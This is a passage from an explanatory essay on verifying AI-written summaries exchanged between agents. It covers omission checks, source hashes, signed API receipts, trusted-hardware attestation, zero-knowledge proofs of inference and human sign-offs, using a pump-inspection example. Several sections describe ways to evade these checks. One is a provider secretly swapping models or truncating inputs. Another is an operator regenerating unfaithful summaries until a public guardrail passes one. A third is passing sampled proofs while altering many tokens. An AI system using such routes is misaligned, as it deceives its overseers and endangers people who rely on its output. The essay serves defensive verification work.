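The sentence "Inspectors found that 2 of 14 pumps leak" is harder to catch than the one about safety. Its annotation links to "Two of the 14 pumps leaked, both above 6 bar", and a support checker can reasonably pass it because the inspectors did find two leaking pumps. A person who reads the passage would probably notice that the sentence leaves out the pressure, but a program that reports only "supported" or "not supported" doesn't show the omission.

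Both directions of CAMS's final check start from the summary, so neither reveals what the summary omits. In Guan's tests, the extraction stage found 81% of the important facts in human-written summaries of the same articles, so the rest never reached the later stages. When choosing claims, CAMS also gives more weight to those repeated across documents. This is sensible for news, but it would not help a caveat like the 12 untested pumps, which the inspectors mentioned only once.

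How finely the sources are divided affects whether an omission shows up. The summary doesn't omit source A under the definition in Wang and colleagues' survey, because A supports the summary's first sentence. If the sources are divided into sentences, the summary omits "The other 12 were not tested above 4 bar" but not the sentence about the leaks, even though it leaves out half of that sentence. The missing pressure shows up only if the sentence about the leaks is split into separate facts.

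In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in notes that AI systems write from recorded medical consultations. They built pairs of notes that differed by a single error and tested whether language models rated the flawed note lower. Across eight judge setups, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing, where guessing would score 0.5. Their explanation is that an omission leaves no text for the model to examine.

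Their remedy is to turn the question around. A model first lists the facts established in the consultation, and then looks for each one in the note. For the pumps, the list would be:

1. There are 14 pumps.
2. Two of them leaked.
3. Both leaked above 6 bar.
4. Nobody tested the other 12 above 4 bar.
5. The maker rates the pumps for 5 bar.

Facts 3 and 4 are missing from the summary, and a checker working through the list has a specific question to answer about each. In the medical notes, this approach improved detection but still missed most omissions. A version that checked each fact separately flagged 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. A version that did everything in a single prompt flagged 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

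A summary is supposed to leave things out, so a list of missing facts still has to be sorted by importance. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same details without guidance, the models agreed barely more often than chance. Written grading rules improved agreement considerably. An operator could write such rules for pumps, for example that a summary must never drop a pressure from a test result. The rewriting agent would then have to follow them, and if it didn't, the receiving agent would need the sources to find out.

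### Nanopublications

Scientists began storing claims together with their sources well before language models wrote summaries. Groth and colleagues described nanopublications in 2010, according to *Nanopublication-Based Semantic Publishing and Reviewing* (2022). A nanopublication is a small data file containing one claim, or a few closely related ones, in a formal language that programs can read.

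A nanopublication records a claim, the claim's origin and the nanopublication's own origin in separate parts. In an example from *Nanopublications* (2018), the claim is that a certain interaction exists. The "provenance" part links the claim to a study reported in a 1985 paper, and the "publication info" part describes how the nanopublication was created. This makes it possible to credit different people for the claim and the nanopublication. *PAV ontology* (2013), which presents a vocabulary for recording authorship and versions, shows a nanopublication that separately names the scientist who made the claim and whoever put it into the format.

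In the pump example, the claim could be that two pumps leaked above 6 bar. The file would list the inspectors as the claim's authors, the inspection report as its source, and the rewriting agent as the file's creator. If another agent copied the file into a different collection, readers could still tell who found the leaks and who wrote them up. People can publish reviews in the same format, so someone who checked the claim against the report could publish the verdict as a separate nanopublication.

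The format suits short, regular statements such as "this gene is related to that disease". Much of what matters in an inspection report is in its conditions and gaps, and whoever translates the report into it can lose them just as a summarizer can. The link to the 1985 paper is only somebody's statement about where the claim came from, as is a derivation recorded in PROV.

### Private, changed and vanished sources

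An annotation is of little use if the receiving agent can't open the source, or if the source has changed since the rewriting agent read it. *Provenance-Centered Dataset of Drug-Drug Interactions* (2015) describes trusty URIs, a partial solution used with nanopublications. These web identifiers contain a hash of the content they point to, so a reader can tell whether a retrieved file is the original. According to *Living Literature Reviews* (2021), people can also publish nanopublications to a network of independent servers that keep several copies, so they remain available if one server fails. The copies protect the nanopublications, but not necessarily the papers they cite.

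*Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes something similar for claims that agents exchange through A2A or through MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools and data. When an agent cites a source, it sends the source's address, a word-for-word excerpt, the retrieval time and a hash of the retrieved content. The receiving agent fetches the source again, hashes it and must reject the claim if the hashes differ. If the check doesn't finish within an agreed time, the claim counts as unverifiable.

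This rule catches a source that somebody has quietly rewritten. It also rejects a claim if somebody corrects a typo elsewhere in the document, even if the cited excerpt is unchanged. The proposal also does not stop an agent from inventing an inspection report and putting it at an address the agent controls, as Kadaboina acknowledges. The excerpt and the digest would both match. A receiving agent that needs to know who wrote the report has to look for the inspectors' signature.

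Private sources are more difficult. Suppose the owner of the plant refuses to release the inspection report. The rewriting agent can still send the quotation, and the receiving agent can judge whether those words, if genuine, would support the sentence, but it can't tell whether the inspectors wrote them. A quotable signature of the kind Boyar and colleagues designed could let it check, as long as the inspectors had signed the report that way.

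Without a signature, the receiving agent could search for the same words elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* recommends that online platforms show readers where else on the web a text appears word for word. This requires no help from whoever produced the text. The memo concedes that a match won't always exist and doesn't always establish authenticity. A confidential report would normally have no match.

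### Claims that need several passages

Critics can also object that the best sentences in a summary often have no single source passage. "Both leaks occurred above the maker's limit" is faithful to A and B, but a checker that compares it with one document at a time would reject it both times. CAMS avoids this by checking the sentence against all the cited passages together. A reader who has both passages still has to work out how they combine, which gets harder with more passages.

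Kadaboina handles such claims separately from citations. For an inference, the agent has to list its premises, its conclusion and the method it used to get from one to the other. For the sentence about the leaks, the premises would be that both leaks occurred above 6 bar and that the limit is 5 bar. A program can confirm that anything above 6 is above 5, and it gets the same answer every time.

The same procedure would show that the sentence about safety is unsupported. To conclude that the pumps are safe at 5 bar, the agent would need a premise about how the 12 untested pumps behave at that pressure, and it has no passage to cite for that premise.

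Most inferences in ordinary prose are looser than this, so the checker would probably be a language model. Kadaboina notes that commercial models can give different answers to the same question at different times. A record of the premises and the verdict would still let an auditor repeat the check and see whether the result changed, but the record wouldn't prove that the conclusion follows from the premises.

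If the agent wrote intermediate texts, such as a summary of each document and then a summary of those summaries, the annotation should cover them too. *VeriTrail* (2025) presents a method that traces a claim back through such texts to passages in the original sources. If the claim lacks support, the method also identifies the step that probably introduced the unsupported content.

### The cost of making and using annotations

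CAMS costs about eight times as much to run as a single request to a language model. It takes 75 seconds per summary, or about 35 if it processes the articles in parallel, compared with 10 for the single request. Most of the cost comes from extracting the claims, so it rises with the number and length of the sources even when the summary stays short.

Guan weighs the extra 65 seconds that CAMS takes to write a summary against the 22 seconds it saves on each claim that somebody checks. A reader who checks three claims saves 66 seconds, which is more than the extra writing time, assuming the reader would have checked those claims anyway. Guan accepts that CAMS is a poor choice for summaries that people only skim, and recommends it for legal, medical and similar work.

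Even readers with good reason to check an AI's claims may not do it. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built an interface that breaks an AI's answer and the underlying research papers into claims. It shows which claims in the answer are supported, which aren't, and which claims from the papers the answer leaves out. They had 26 researchers edit AI-written text, once with this interface and once with ordinary source citations.

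The researchers trusted the AI less when they used PaperTrail, but they relied on it just as much, judging by how much they changed its text. They liked the idea of a detailed breakdown but found the display cluttered, and they were working under time pressure. With only 26 participants, the study could have missed a small change in behaviour.

Software runs its checks however crowded the screen is. An operator can require the receiving agent, before it sets the pressure, to check that the cited passage supports each annotated sentence and to ignore any sentence that fails. The operator pays for the extra computation and depends on the accuracy of the support checker. The agent also needs access to the inspection report, or at least to passages it has good reason to believe are genuine.

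## The view that the making of the summary should be proved

Support checkers make mistakes, and a receiving agent often can't open the sources. Another remedy is to prove how the summary was made. The operator of the rewriting agent normally just states that a certain model read A and B and wrote the summary from them. If the operator has to prove this, it can't lie about the model, the inputs or the steps.

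Even an honest operator may not know these things, because it often rents the model from another company. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways such a company can save money without the customer noticing. The company can answer with a smaller model when it is busy, cut off part of a long input, or reuse its answer to a similar request. Suppose it cut off the last sentence of source A, "The other 12 were not tested above 4 bar." The model could not have mentioned the untested pumps, and nobody could tell from the summary that the model never received that sentence.

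Some evidence suggests that customers don't always get the model they asked for. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit by Zhang and colleagues of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The auditors found 17 such services in 187 research papers, and about 46% of the endpoints they tested failed a model identity check.

### Build records in software

People who install a program usually receive a compiled file, which a build system has translated from source code. They can't easily tell whether the file came from the published source or whether somebody added something during the build. In 2019, Torres-Arias and colleagues presented in-toto, a system for addressing this problem. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step signs digests of its input and output files. The installer can then check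 that the files leaving one step are the ones that entered the next.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades builds partly by how hard their records are to fake. A typical record lists the digest of the finished file, the build service, the source code and the settings. At the lowest level, developers may write the record themselves. At the higher levels, the build service creates and signs it, and at the highest level the developer's build steps can't access the signing key.

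Such a record shows which source code a program came from, but not whether the code is good. If a programmer left a fault in the source, an untampered build carries the fault into the program and the record is still accurate. The record is useful because reviewers can read the source, and a compiler is supposed to produce a program that does what the source specifies. Some projects also make their builds reproducible, so that anyone who repeats the build gets the same bytes.

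Language models don't preserve meaning as dependably as compilers do. Someone who has read the source carefully and knows which model summarized it still doesn't know whether the summary is faithful. A build record for a summary is therefore weaker evidence about the result than a build record for a program, even if both are equally hard to fake.

### Signed receipts in AEX

AEX (Attestation Extension) applies this kind of chained record to language model APIs. The service adds a block of signed data to the answer, and the request and answer otherwise keep their usual form.

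Suppose the plant's software (the client) sends A and B to a model provider through a gateway, a server that forwards requests and sometimes adjusts them.

1. The client's request contains A, B and an instruction to summarize them. Its digest is the request commitment. The client can also include a random number, so that nobody can pass off an old answer as a new one.
2. If the gateway changes the request, for example by filling in a default setting, it signs a receipt with the digests of the request before and after the change.
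3. The provider hashes the complete output of the model and signs a receipt that ties this digest to the request. Call the digest 3f.
4. If the gateway changes the output, for example by shortening it, it signs a receipt with the old digest, 3f, the new digest, 91, and a label for the policy it applied.
5. The gateway checks the earlier receipts and signs a final attestation that includes them and the digest 91.
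6. The client hashes the request it sent and the answer it received, checks every signature, and checks that the chain closes. The chain has to start at 3f, each receipt has to start where the previous one ended, and the last has to end at 91, the digest of the text in the client's hands.

If someone altered the answer after the gateway signed it, the client would get a digest other than 91 and reject it. If the gateway left out its own receipt, there would be a gap between 3f and 91.

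The client chooses whether the digest covers the whole request, all but some named fields, or only certain named fields. In the last case, AEX also records which of those fields were absent, so a gateway can't fill one in undetected.

Many services send an answer in pieces while the model is still writing. AEX hashes each piece together with its position to get *H*(*i*), and then computes

chain(*i*) = SHA-256(chain(*i* − 1), *H*(*i*)),

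starting from a value that depends on the request. Removing, adding or reordering a piece changes the final value. If the connection broke after "Two of the 14 pumps leaked" and before "both above 6 bar", the client would notice that the final attestation was missing. A provider can also sign checkpoints along the way, so that the client can verify the first part before the rest arrives. AEX forbids checkpoints when a gateway has rewritten the output, because a checkpoint on the provider's original text proves nothing about the beginning of the gateway's version.

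These checks are fast. In Guan's tests on a single machine, verification took a median of 0.5 milliseconds for a simple answer and 0.7 milliseconds for one with a rewritten output. The tests used a simulator instead of a real model, so they measure only the time the protocol takes.

Guan notes that AEX does not prove which model weights the provider used, or that the provider added no hidden instructions or documents. It also does not prove that a transform is "semantically correct, reasonable, or minimal". If the provider's model wrote "2 of 14 pumps leaked above 6 bar" and the gateway shortened this to "2 of 14 pumps leak", the chain would still verify. The client would have only the digest of the original, so it couldn't read the words that the gateway removed.

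The client also has to decide which signers it trusts. Song objects that a receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. The methods that follow try to replace that statement with stronger evidence.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer where a program runs in isolation. Even the operating system can't read or change the program's memory. The hardware can also sign a statement about the program for people elsewhere, which is called remote attestation.

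Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the procedure. When the program loads, the hardware computes a digest *m* of its code, called the measurement. The program takes an input *x*, produces an output *r*, and computes

*d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).

The hardware signs *m* and *d* with a protected key that the verifier can trace to the chip maker or cloud company. The verifier computes *m* from the published code, recomputes *d* from the input and output, and checks the signature.

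In the pump example, *x* would be the two documents and the instruction, and *r* would be the summary. A valid attestation would show that this program received A and B and returned this summary. If the program had also fed the model a sales brochure, the verifier could find that step in the published code.

The attestation has to include *d*. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) distinguishes remote attestation, which shows what software is on a device, from proof of execution, which also shows that a specific function ran on a specific input and produced a specific output. With remote attestation alone, an operator could install the right program but send a summary written elsewhere.

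Someone also has to audit the code. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a study of services that route requests to models, says that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity". The measurement is a digest of the compiled program, so a verifier learns little from it unless somebody has audited the source and can compile it into the same program. The operator therefore needs a reproducible build as well as trusted hardware.

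The verifier has to trust the maker of the hardware instead of the operator. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes this method for AI systems that help funders judge applications. It says the evidence also depends on how well the maker built the environment and on whether the list of approved software is up to date. Researchers have broken several kinds of trusted hardware, some by measuring side effects such as timing and others by tampering with the machine. An attacker who extracts the signing key can attest to a program that never ran, and an operator that keeps the machine in its own building has the physical access to try to extract it.

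Trusted hardware reduces throughput relatively little. Song cites measurements on an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, in which throughput fell by 2.9% with 64 requests running at once and by 15.4% with one. But the operator can use only chips that support trusted hardware, which excludes some of the specialized AI chips that large cloud companies use.

The attestation doesn't cover a model that runs outside the protected environment. Jin and colleagues ran their agent inside such an environment on Amazon's cloud, but the agent sent its requests to GPT-5.1 over the internet. The published code shows what the agent sent and where. The agent can also check that it is connected to the genuine service, but the verifier still has to trust the company that runs the model.

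### Running the model again

Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can generate the summary again and compare the results. Reproducible builds use the same idea, and the checker doesn't need special hardware or new mathematics.

Checking a result by repeating the run works less neatly for language models than for compilers. Models calculate with rounded numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order can change with the hardware or with the number of requests a server handles together. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a tiny numerical difference can occasionally change which token it picks. Every later token then depends on that changed text, so two runs can produce different summaries even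 if nobody tampered with either.

Several methods allow for small differences. In TOPLOC, as Song describes it, the provider keeps a record of some of the values the model calculated, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and tests whether its values are close enough to the recorded ones. This takes much less time than writing the text again, because the model can process all the tokens of an existing text together, a step called prefill, but has to write new ones one at a time.

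In another method, Verde, several parties run the same model and a referee settles disagreements, which works only if at least one party is honest. Verde also makes the calculations exactly repeatable, which slows a single graphics processor (GPU) by 58% to 98% at the number format tested.

In all these methods the checker needs the weights and the full input. A company that sells access to a secret model won't give its customers the weights, and the plant's owner may not want to give a stranger the inspection report. An auditor they both trust could do the checking, but the receiving agent would then have to take the auditor's word that the results matched.

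### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Inference is the running of a trained model on an input. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a text without revealing the weights, much as the editor in the cropping example proved where the pixels came from without revealing the photograph. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, gives the statement to prove as

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*),

where *y* is the output, *F* the model's calculation, *W* the weights, *x* the prompt and *r* the seed for any random choices. The provider publishes a commitment to *W* beforehand, which works like a digest. It can't switch to other weights later without the proof failing.

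The verifier has to trust the mathematics, the software that checks the proof, and whoever says that the commitment belongs to the right model, but not the provider, a chip maker or an auditor. The software is a concern. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic has machine-checked proofs for the protocol behind its prototype, FlashProve. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the machine-checked version and the running code all match.

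The main obstacle is the amount of computation a proof requires. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that it took about 104 seconds on a 32-thread processor to prove that the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, had processed 16 tokens. Systems that use GPUs can now handle much larger models. The times in this table come from different hardware and different lengths of text, so they show only rough magnitudes.

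| System | Model | Time to make the proof | Size of the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400B) | about 110 tokens per second | 18.8 MB | 17 s |

The figures for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Song calls FlashProve the most efficient system of its kind and puts its proving time at around 71 to 93 times the prefill time per GPU on a common serving system. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable, but the baseline is Sable's own serving software, so the two ratios aren't directly comparable. At public GPU prices, Sable's proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. That would be far too much for every message in a chat service, but an operator might well pay it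 for a summary that determines the working pressure of a plant.

Song's more serious complaint is that these systems prove the computation of a surrogate model. The proofs work with whole numbers, so the systems' makers replace the ordinary model with an integer version, which sometimes chooses different words. An honest provider that ran the ordinary model may therefore be unable to prove its answer. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports a test in which none of 192 replies from the ordinary version of FlashProve's model matched the integer version's first choice at every token.

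A provider can avoid the mismatch by serving the integer version to its customers, as Solberg proposes, but they then get a slightly different model. On one standard collection of text, Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same first choice of token as the original 86.3% of the time. The integer versions of two related models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Tests of how often the model writes unfaithful summaries would have to use the integer version.

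By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token of the reply, although the provider can choose to have every token checked against a looser rule. According to Solberg, a reply that someone has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. If a summary read "No pump leaked below 6 bar, but 12 were not tested above 4 bar", someone could cut everything after the comma and still have a valid proof. Sable's proof would reveal the cut because it covers every token and the rule for stopping. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg recommends them only for models whose weights are public.

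FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Source A as quoted would fit easily, but a real inspection report might not. Sable's tests went up to 16,384 tokens.

### Proving only a sample

Some researchers cut the cost by proving randomly chosen parts of the calculation. The provider first commits to every intermediate value, and then has to open a few that it couldn't predict. If a fraction *f* of the parts is wrong and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one wrong part is

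1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

When half of the parts are wrong, ten checks catch the provider 99.9% of the time. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, a method of this kind took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the calculation, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The method assumes that different models leave measurably different traces, which is a weaker basis than the cryptographic assumptions behind zkLLM.

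Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, also checks samples, and it works with the ordinary model instead of an integer version. On a very small model, making a proof took about 103 times as long as writing the answer, so Song suggests proving about 1% of answers. A receiving agent whose summary isn't among them can only trust that the risk of an audit kept the provider honest.

Sampling is suited to catching large-scale cheating, such as using a cheaper model for the whole answer. A provider that changes only a little may be able to retry the proof until the random choices miss the change, so Song guarantees detection only above a threshold. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass, though in the pump summary the single word "safe" is enough to cause harm.

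### What a proved process is worth to the reader

Suppose the operator proves everything about how the pump summary was made. The receiving agent then knows that the named model received all of A and B, a neutral instruction and nothing else, and that nobody edited the summary it wrote. The proof doesn't show whether the summary's sentence "The pumps are safe at their rated pressure" is correct.

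The proof does rule out several explanations for the sentence, such as someone cutting off the end of source A, slipping in a brochure, or telling the model to sound reassuring. It also makes the model's track record relevant, because without the proof the summary might have come from an untested model.

A track record doesn't help readers tell the model's good summaries from its bad ones. The proof also doesn't explain why the model wrote "safe". Belay (2026) points out in *Towards Computational Provenance* that two runs can reach the same answer by different internal routes, which records such as AEX's don't distinguish. Belay built small models that do arithmetic and record an intermediate value as they work. The value slightly changed the choice of words in a short report, and a detector recovered it correctly in all 128 matched pairs of runs in each test. These models had to pass through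 intermediate values that Belay had defined in advance. In a further experiment without that requirement, Belay couldn't find a usable value. This method can't yet show how a large model arrived at a sentence about pumps.

### Proving that a checker ran

One objection is that proving how a summary was made doesn't prove that it is faithful to its source. The best reply is to make a fidelity check part of the process. The program that writes the summary would also check whether the source supports each sentence, and the proof would cover the results. The operator then couldn't skip the check or change "not supported" to "supported".

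Jin and colleagues built something close to this. Their system proves that an agent's answer went through a guardrail, a program that screens answers before users see them. One guardrail they tried is Loki, an open-source tool that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for evidence about each. A public program containing the guardrail runs in trusted hardware and controls all input to and output from the developer's private agent. The attestation covers the guardrail's code and settings, the user's input and the final answer.

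The researchers then tested whether verification would catch tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100, and the answer itself in another 100, and verification failed every time. Running Loki took 20.4 seconds on average in the protected environment and 16.0 seconds outside it. The attestation added about a tenth of a second. The rented computer cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times as much as an ordinary machine that could run the agent, mainly because the protected environment needs more memory.

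*KNOX* (2026), a design for running AI agents under regulatory rules, goes further and attests each model call and each decision its monitoring program makes. It also ties the rules to the inputs they came from, so nobody can later substitute more permissive rules. A support checker needs similar protection for its settings. If the checker passes any sentence it gives a probability of at least 0.5, an operator who could lower that threshold to 0.1 without changing the measurement would get many more sentences through.

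Neither system checks a summary against its sources, but the same arrangement would work for that. The attested program would hash A and B, have the model write the summary, and give the checker each sentence with the documents cited for it. The attestation would cover the two hashes, the summary and the checker's verdicts.

This would be most useful when the inspection report is confidential. The program could read the report inside the protected environment, verify the inspectors' signature, and release only the summary and the verdicts. Without seeing the report, the receiving agent would learn that a known checker had compared the summary with the genuine version. If the agent can open A and B, it can run the checker itself, and the attestation saves little more than computing time.

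A zero-knowledge proof could do the same job without trusted hardware, if the checker is a type of language model that the proof system supports. Infobae reports that Anthropic suggests using FlashProve, among other uses, to prove that a particular model carried out a security analysis. The operator would need a second proof to cover the checker's run, and error rates for the integer version of the checker.

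### When the proved checker is wrong

Suppose the checker receives "The pumps are safe at their rated pressure" together with A and B. It finds mentions of pumps, a rating of 5 bar and leaks only above 6 bar, and wrongly returns "supported". The hardware signs this verdict along with the rest. The receiving agent successfully verifies the signature, the measurement and the digests, but this shows only that this checker passed the sentence.

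The sentence about the leaks would probably pass too, even with a better checker, because checking whether the source supports a sentence doesn't detect that the pressure was left out. The operator could add a second checker for omissions, but the attestation would carry over that checker's mistakes in the same way.

For this reason, Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety. In their tests, Loki missed about a fifth of the factually wrong answers. They also point out that the guardrail has to be public for users to verify it, so a dishonest developer can study it and look for wrong answers that pass.

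The developer may not even need to study it. Suppose a support checker catches 81% of unfaithful summaries, the rate at which Loki caught wrong answers. An operator that wants a reassuring summary has its agent write ten unfaithful versions. If the checker's mistakes on them are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.81^10 ≈ 0.88.

The operator sends only the version that passed, with a genuine attestation. The checker's mistakes would not be fully independent, since a checker that rejects one version will often reject a similar one. Still, the error rate that testers measured on ordinary summaries no longer applies when someone has selected the summary because it passed. The attested program could number its attempts and sign the failures as well, but the operator could start a fresh copy of the program for each attempt. To prevent that, somebody outside the operator's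 control would have to record every start.

Jin and colleagues advise users to insist on best-practice guardrails, and expect researchers and users to decide together which guardrails qualify. For the pumps, someone would have to decide that a particular checker is reliable enough to use when setting the pressure. A valid attestation identifies the checker's code, but not a person who will take responsibility for that decision.

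## The view that someone answerable should sign for accuracy

An operator can prove that a particular checker passed a summary, but somebody still has to decide whether to trust the checker's verdict. Another remedy is for a named reviewer to compare the summary with its sources and sign a statement of the result, called a sign-off. The reviewer should be answerable for the sign-off, meaning able to explain the check if asked and likely to lose money or reputation if the statement is wrong.

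No exact rule separates faithful summaries from unfaithful ones, so someone has to judge. U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* leave a similar judgement to the jury in jury trials. When a party uses other evidence to prove what a document says instead of producing the document, as the rules sometimes allow, the jury decides whether that evidence "accurately reflects the content".

A receiving agent without the documents needs someone to have compared the summary with them, and a reviewer who signs off states that they have done so. A reviewer who is answerable for mistakes also has a reason to check carefully, and the plant manager has someone to question when things go wrong.

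### What a sign-off should state

A reader needs to know who made the check, which sources and claims it covered, how the reviewer went about it, and what the reviewer would not vouch for. Here is an invented sign-off for the pump summary:

> I am Lena Brandt, a pump engineer, and I reviewed this summary (digest begins 5c07) for Northway Inspection on 2 October 2026. I read all of document A (digest begins 1a9e) and document B (digest begins 7e42), and used no other sources. I compared each sentence of the summary with both documents, then looked in the summary for every test result and pressure limit they contain. Sentence 1 gives the correct number of pumps but leaves out that both leaks occurred above 6 bar, so it is not a basis for judging the pumps at lower pressures. Sentence 2 is not supported, because the inspectors did not test 12 of the pumps above 4 bar and B gives only a rating.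 I did not check whether A and B are correct. Northway will pay up to $50,000 for losses that result from an error in this check.

The second half of the method matters because the first half alone could have let sentence 1 through. The digests matter because the agent may revise the summary after the check. Brandt would probably send this summary back, and she would then have to check the agent's new version, which would have a new digest.

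If Brandt had signed only "Approved", she could have meant that she had compared every sentence with the sources, that she had skimmed the summary and it looked fine, or that Northway was happy to send it. Because the word fits all three, it would be hard to show later that she had said anything false. The longer sign-off contains several statements that a person with A and B could disprove if they were false, which puts her at more risk and gives the reader more reason to believe her.

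A careless reviewer can still copy the longer form without doing the work. The dates and times on sign-offs help a little in detecting this. If Brandt signed 400 of them in an eight-hour day, she had an average of 72 seconds for each, not enough to read a long inspection report. Careful reviewers miss errors too, so even an honest sign-off is evidence that a summary is faithful to its source, not a guarantee.

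### Translators and notaries

US immigration officials face the receiving agent's problem whenever an applicant submits a document in a language they can't read. The eCFR regulation *Submission and adjudication of benefit requests* requires a full English translation. The translator must certify that the translation is complete and accurate, and that he or she is competent to translate from that language.

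The applicant signs separately and certifies under penalty of perjury that the request and all the evidence submitted with it are true and correct. The translator is therefore responsible for the fidelity of the translation, and the applicant for the truth of what the document says. If a birth certificate gives the wrong year, a translator who repeats it has still certified the translation correctly, but the applicant has vouched for a false date.

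A notary's certificate vouches for who signed a document, not for its accuracy. A notary who watches a translator sign, for example, doesn't have to know the original language. Under the rules that U.S. Courts publish, a document with a notary's certificate of acknowledgment needs no further evidence of its authenticity, so a court can accept it as the document the party says it is. A digital signature with a certificate for the key does roughly the same job as the notary.

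eCFR's *Translation of documents* requires translators in immigration courts to certify that a translation is accurate "to the best of the translator's abilities". A translator who honestly misreads a word has not made a false statement under that wording, so the certificate is only as good as the translator's abilities. The regulations require translators to state that they are competent, but don't require them to pass an exam.

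MIT's *Translations*, a guidance page on immigration documents, says applicants may translate a document themselves but may not certify their own translation. Someone else who understands both languages should compare the two texts and certify the result. The arrangement proposed for summaries is similar, with one party drafting and another checking. As a further check, officials can demand the original document at any time, and can deny the applicant's request if the original doesn't arrive by the deadline.

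A summary is harder to review than a translation. A translation certified as "complete" must leave nothing out, but every summary omits something, so its reviewer has to judge whether the omissions mislead.

### Summaries in US courts

US federal courts have had to deal with misleading omissions because lawyers often summarize large sets of records for juries. A party that wants to prove what a document says must normally produce the original, but Rule 1006 makes an exception for records too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. The party may offer a summary, chart or calculation as evidence if it makes the originals or duplicates available to the other parties at a reasonable time and place. The judge can also order the party to bring them to court.

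The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Bray* (1998) shows how this works. James Bray, a postal clerk in Michigan, and a colleague took cash from stamp sales and lent each other stamps to hide the shortage from auditors. A postal inspector went through their daily sales forms and those of the clerks who replaced them, well over 1,000 in all by the court's estimate, and summarized them in four charts. The charts showed steady sales but growing stamp orders for Bray and his colleague, and nearly equal sales and orders for their replacements. The inspector said this contrast supported the embezzlement charge.

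Bray's lawyer objected that the replacements' charts covered only about four months, so they didn't reflect Christmas, other holidays or changes in postal rates, and might mislead the jury. This objection would make sense even if every figure on the charts were correct, much as "2 of 14 pumps leak" gives the right number but omits the pressure. The trial judge admitted the charts and said the lawyer could raise the point in cross-examination. The appeals court upheld the conviction and noted that even on appeal Bray did not claim that the charts misrepresented the forms.

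The court also listed the requirements for such a summary. The underlying documents must be too many to examine conveniently, available to the other side, and admissible as evidence. The summary must be accurate and not misleading. It must not contain the preparer's own conclusions, even in a caption or a highlighted figure, because jurors may take it into the jury room and see the argument again every time they look at it. The person who supervised its preparation should testify.

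The pump summary would fail this test twice, because "safe" is the agent's own conclusion and the sentence about leaks misleads by omission. Courts differ on conclusions, though, and the Eighth Circuit has allowed assumptions and conclusions in a summary if they rest on evidence in the record. The sentence about safety would still fail, because no such evidence supports it.

The Eighth Circuit also says that the witness who prepared the charts must be available for cross-examination with all the documents used. A reader can't question a signed file, and a Fifth Circuit case shows what a witness's explanation can add. One chart connected people to properties, and the defendant, Ramcharan, complained about it on appeal. The witness who prepared it had testified that Ramcharan was connected only to the properties with a line drawn to her picture. The court concluded that the jury had no reason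 to connect Ramcharan to the others.

The accuracy of these summaries matters a great deal. The committee note on the 2024 amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content* says that a summary may often be the only evidence jurors examine about a large set of documents. It also says that some courts were wrong to tell juries that such summaries were not evidence. According to the note, a judge may exclude a summary that is argumentative or doesn't accurately reflect the records.

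This system depends heavily on having an opponent. Bray's lawyer had a strong motive to look for faults in the charts and a chance to question the man who made them. A receiving agent that reads a summary at night and sets the pressure a second later has no such opponent. The plant's operator could reproduce part of the arrangement by accepting sign-offs only from reviewers who answer questions and let it inspect their sources on request, and by inspecting some of those sources.

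### Editorial responsibility in the EU AI Act

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024), an organization that uses AI to generate or manipulate text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that the text is artificial. It is exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date these rules begin to apply.

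The exemption therefore requires both a checking process and a party who answers for the result. A newspaper that publishes AI summaries of court judgments could qualify if an editor reviews the summaries and the newspaper takes responsibility for them.

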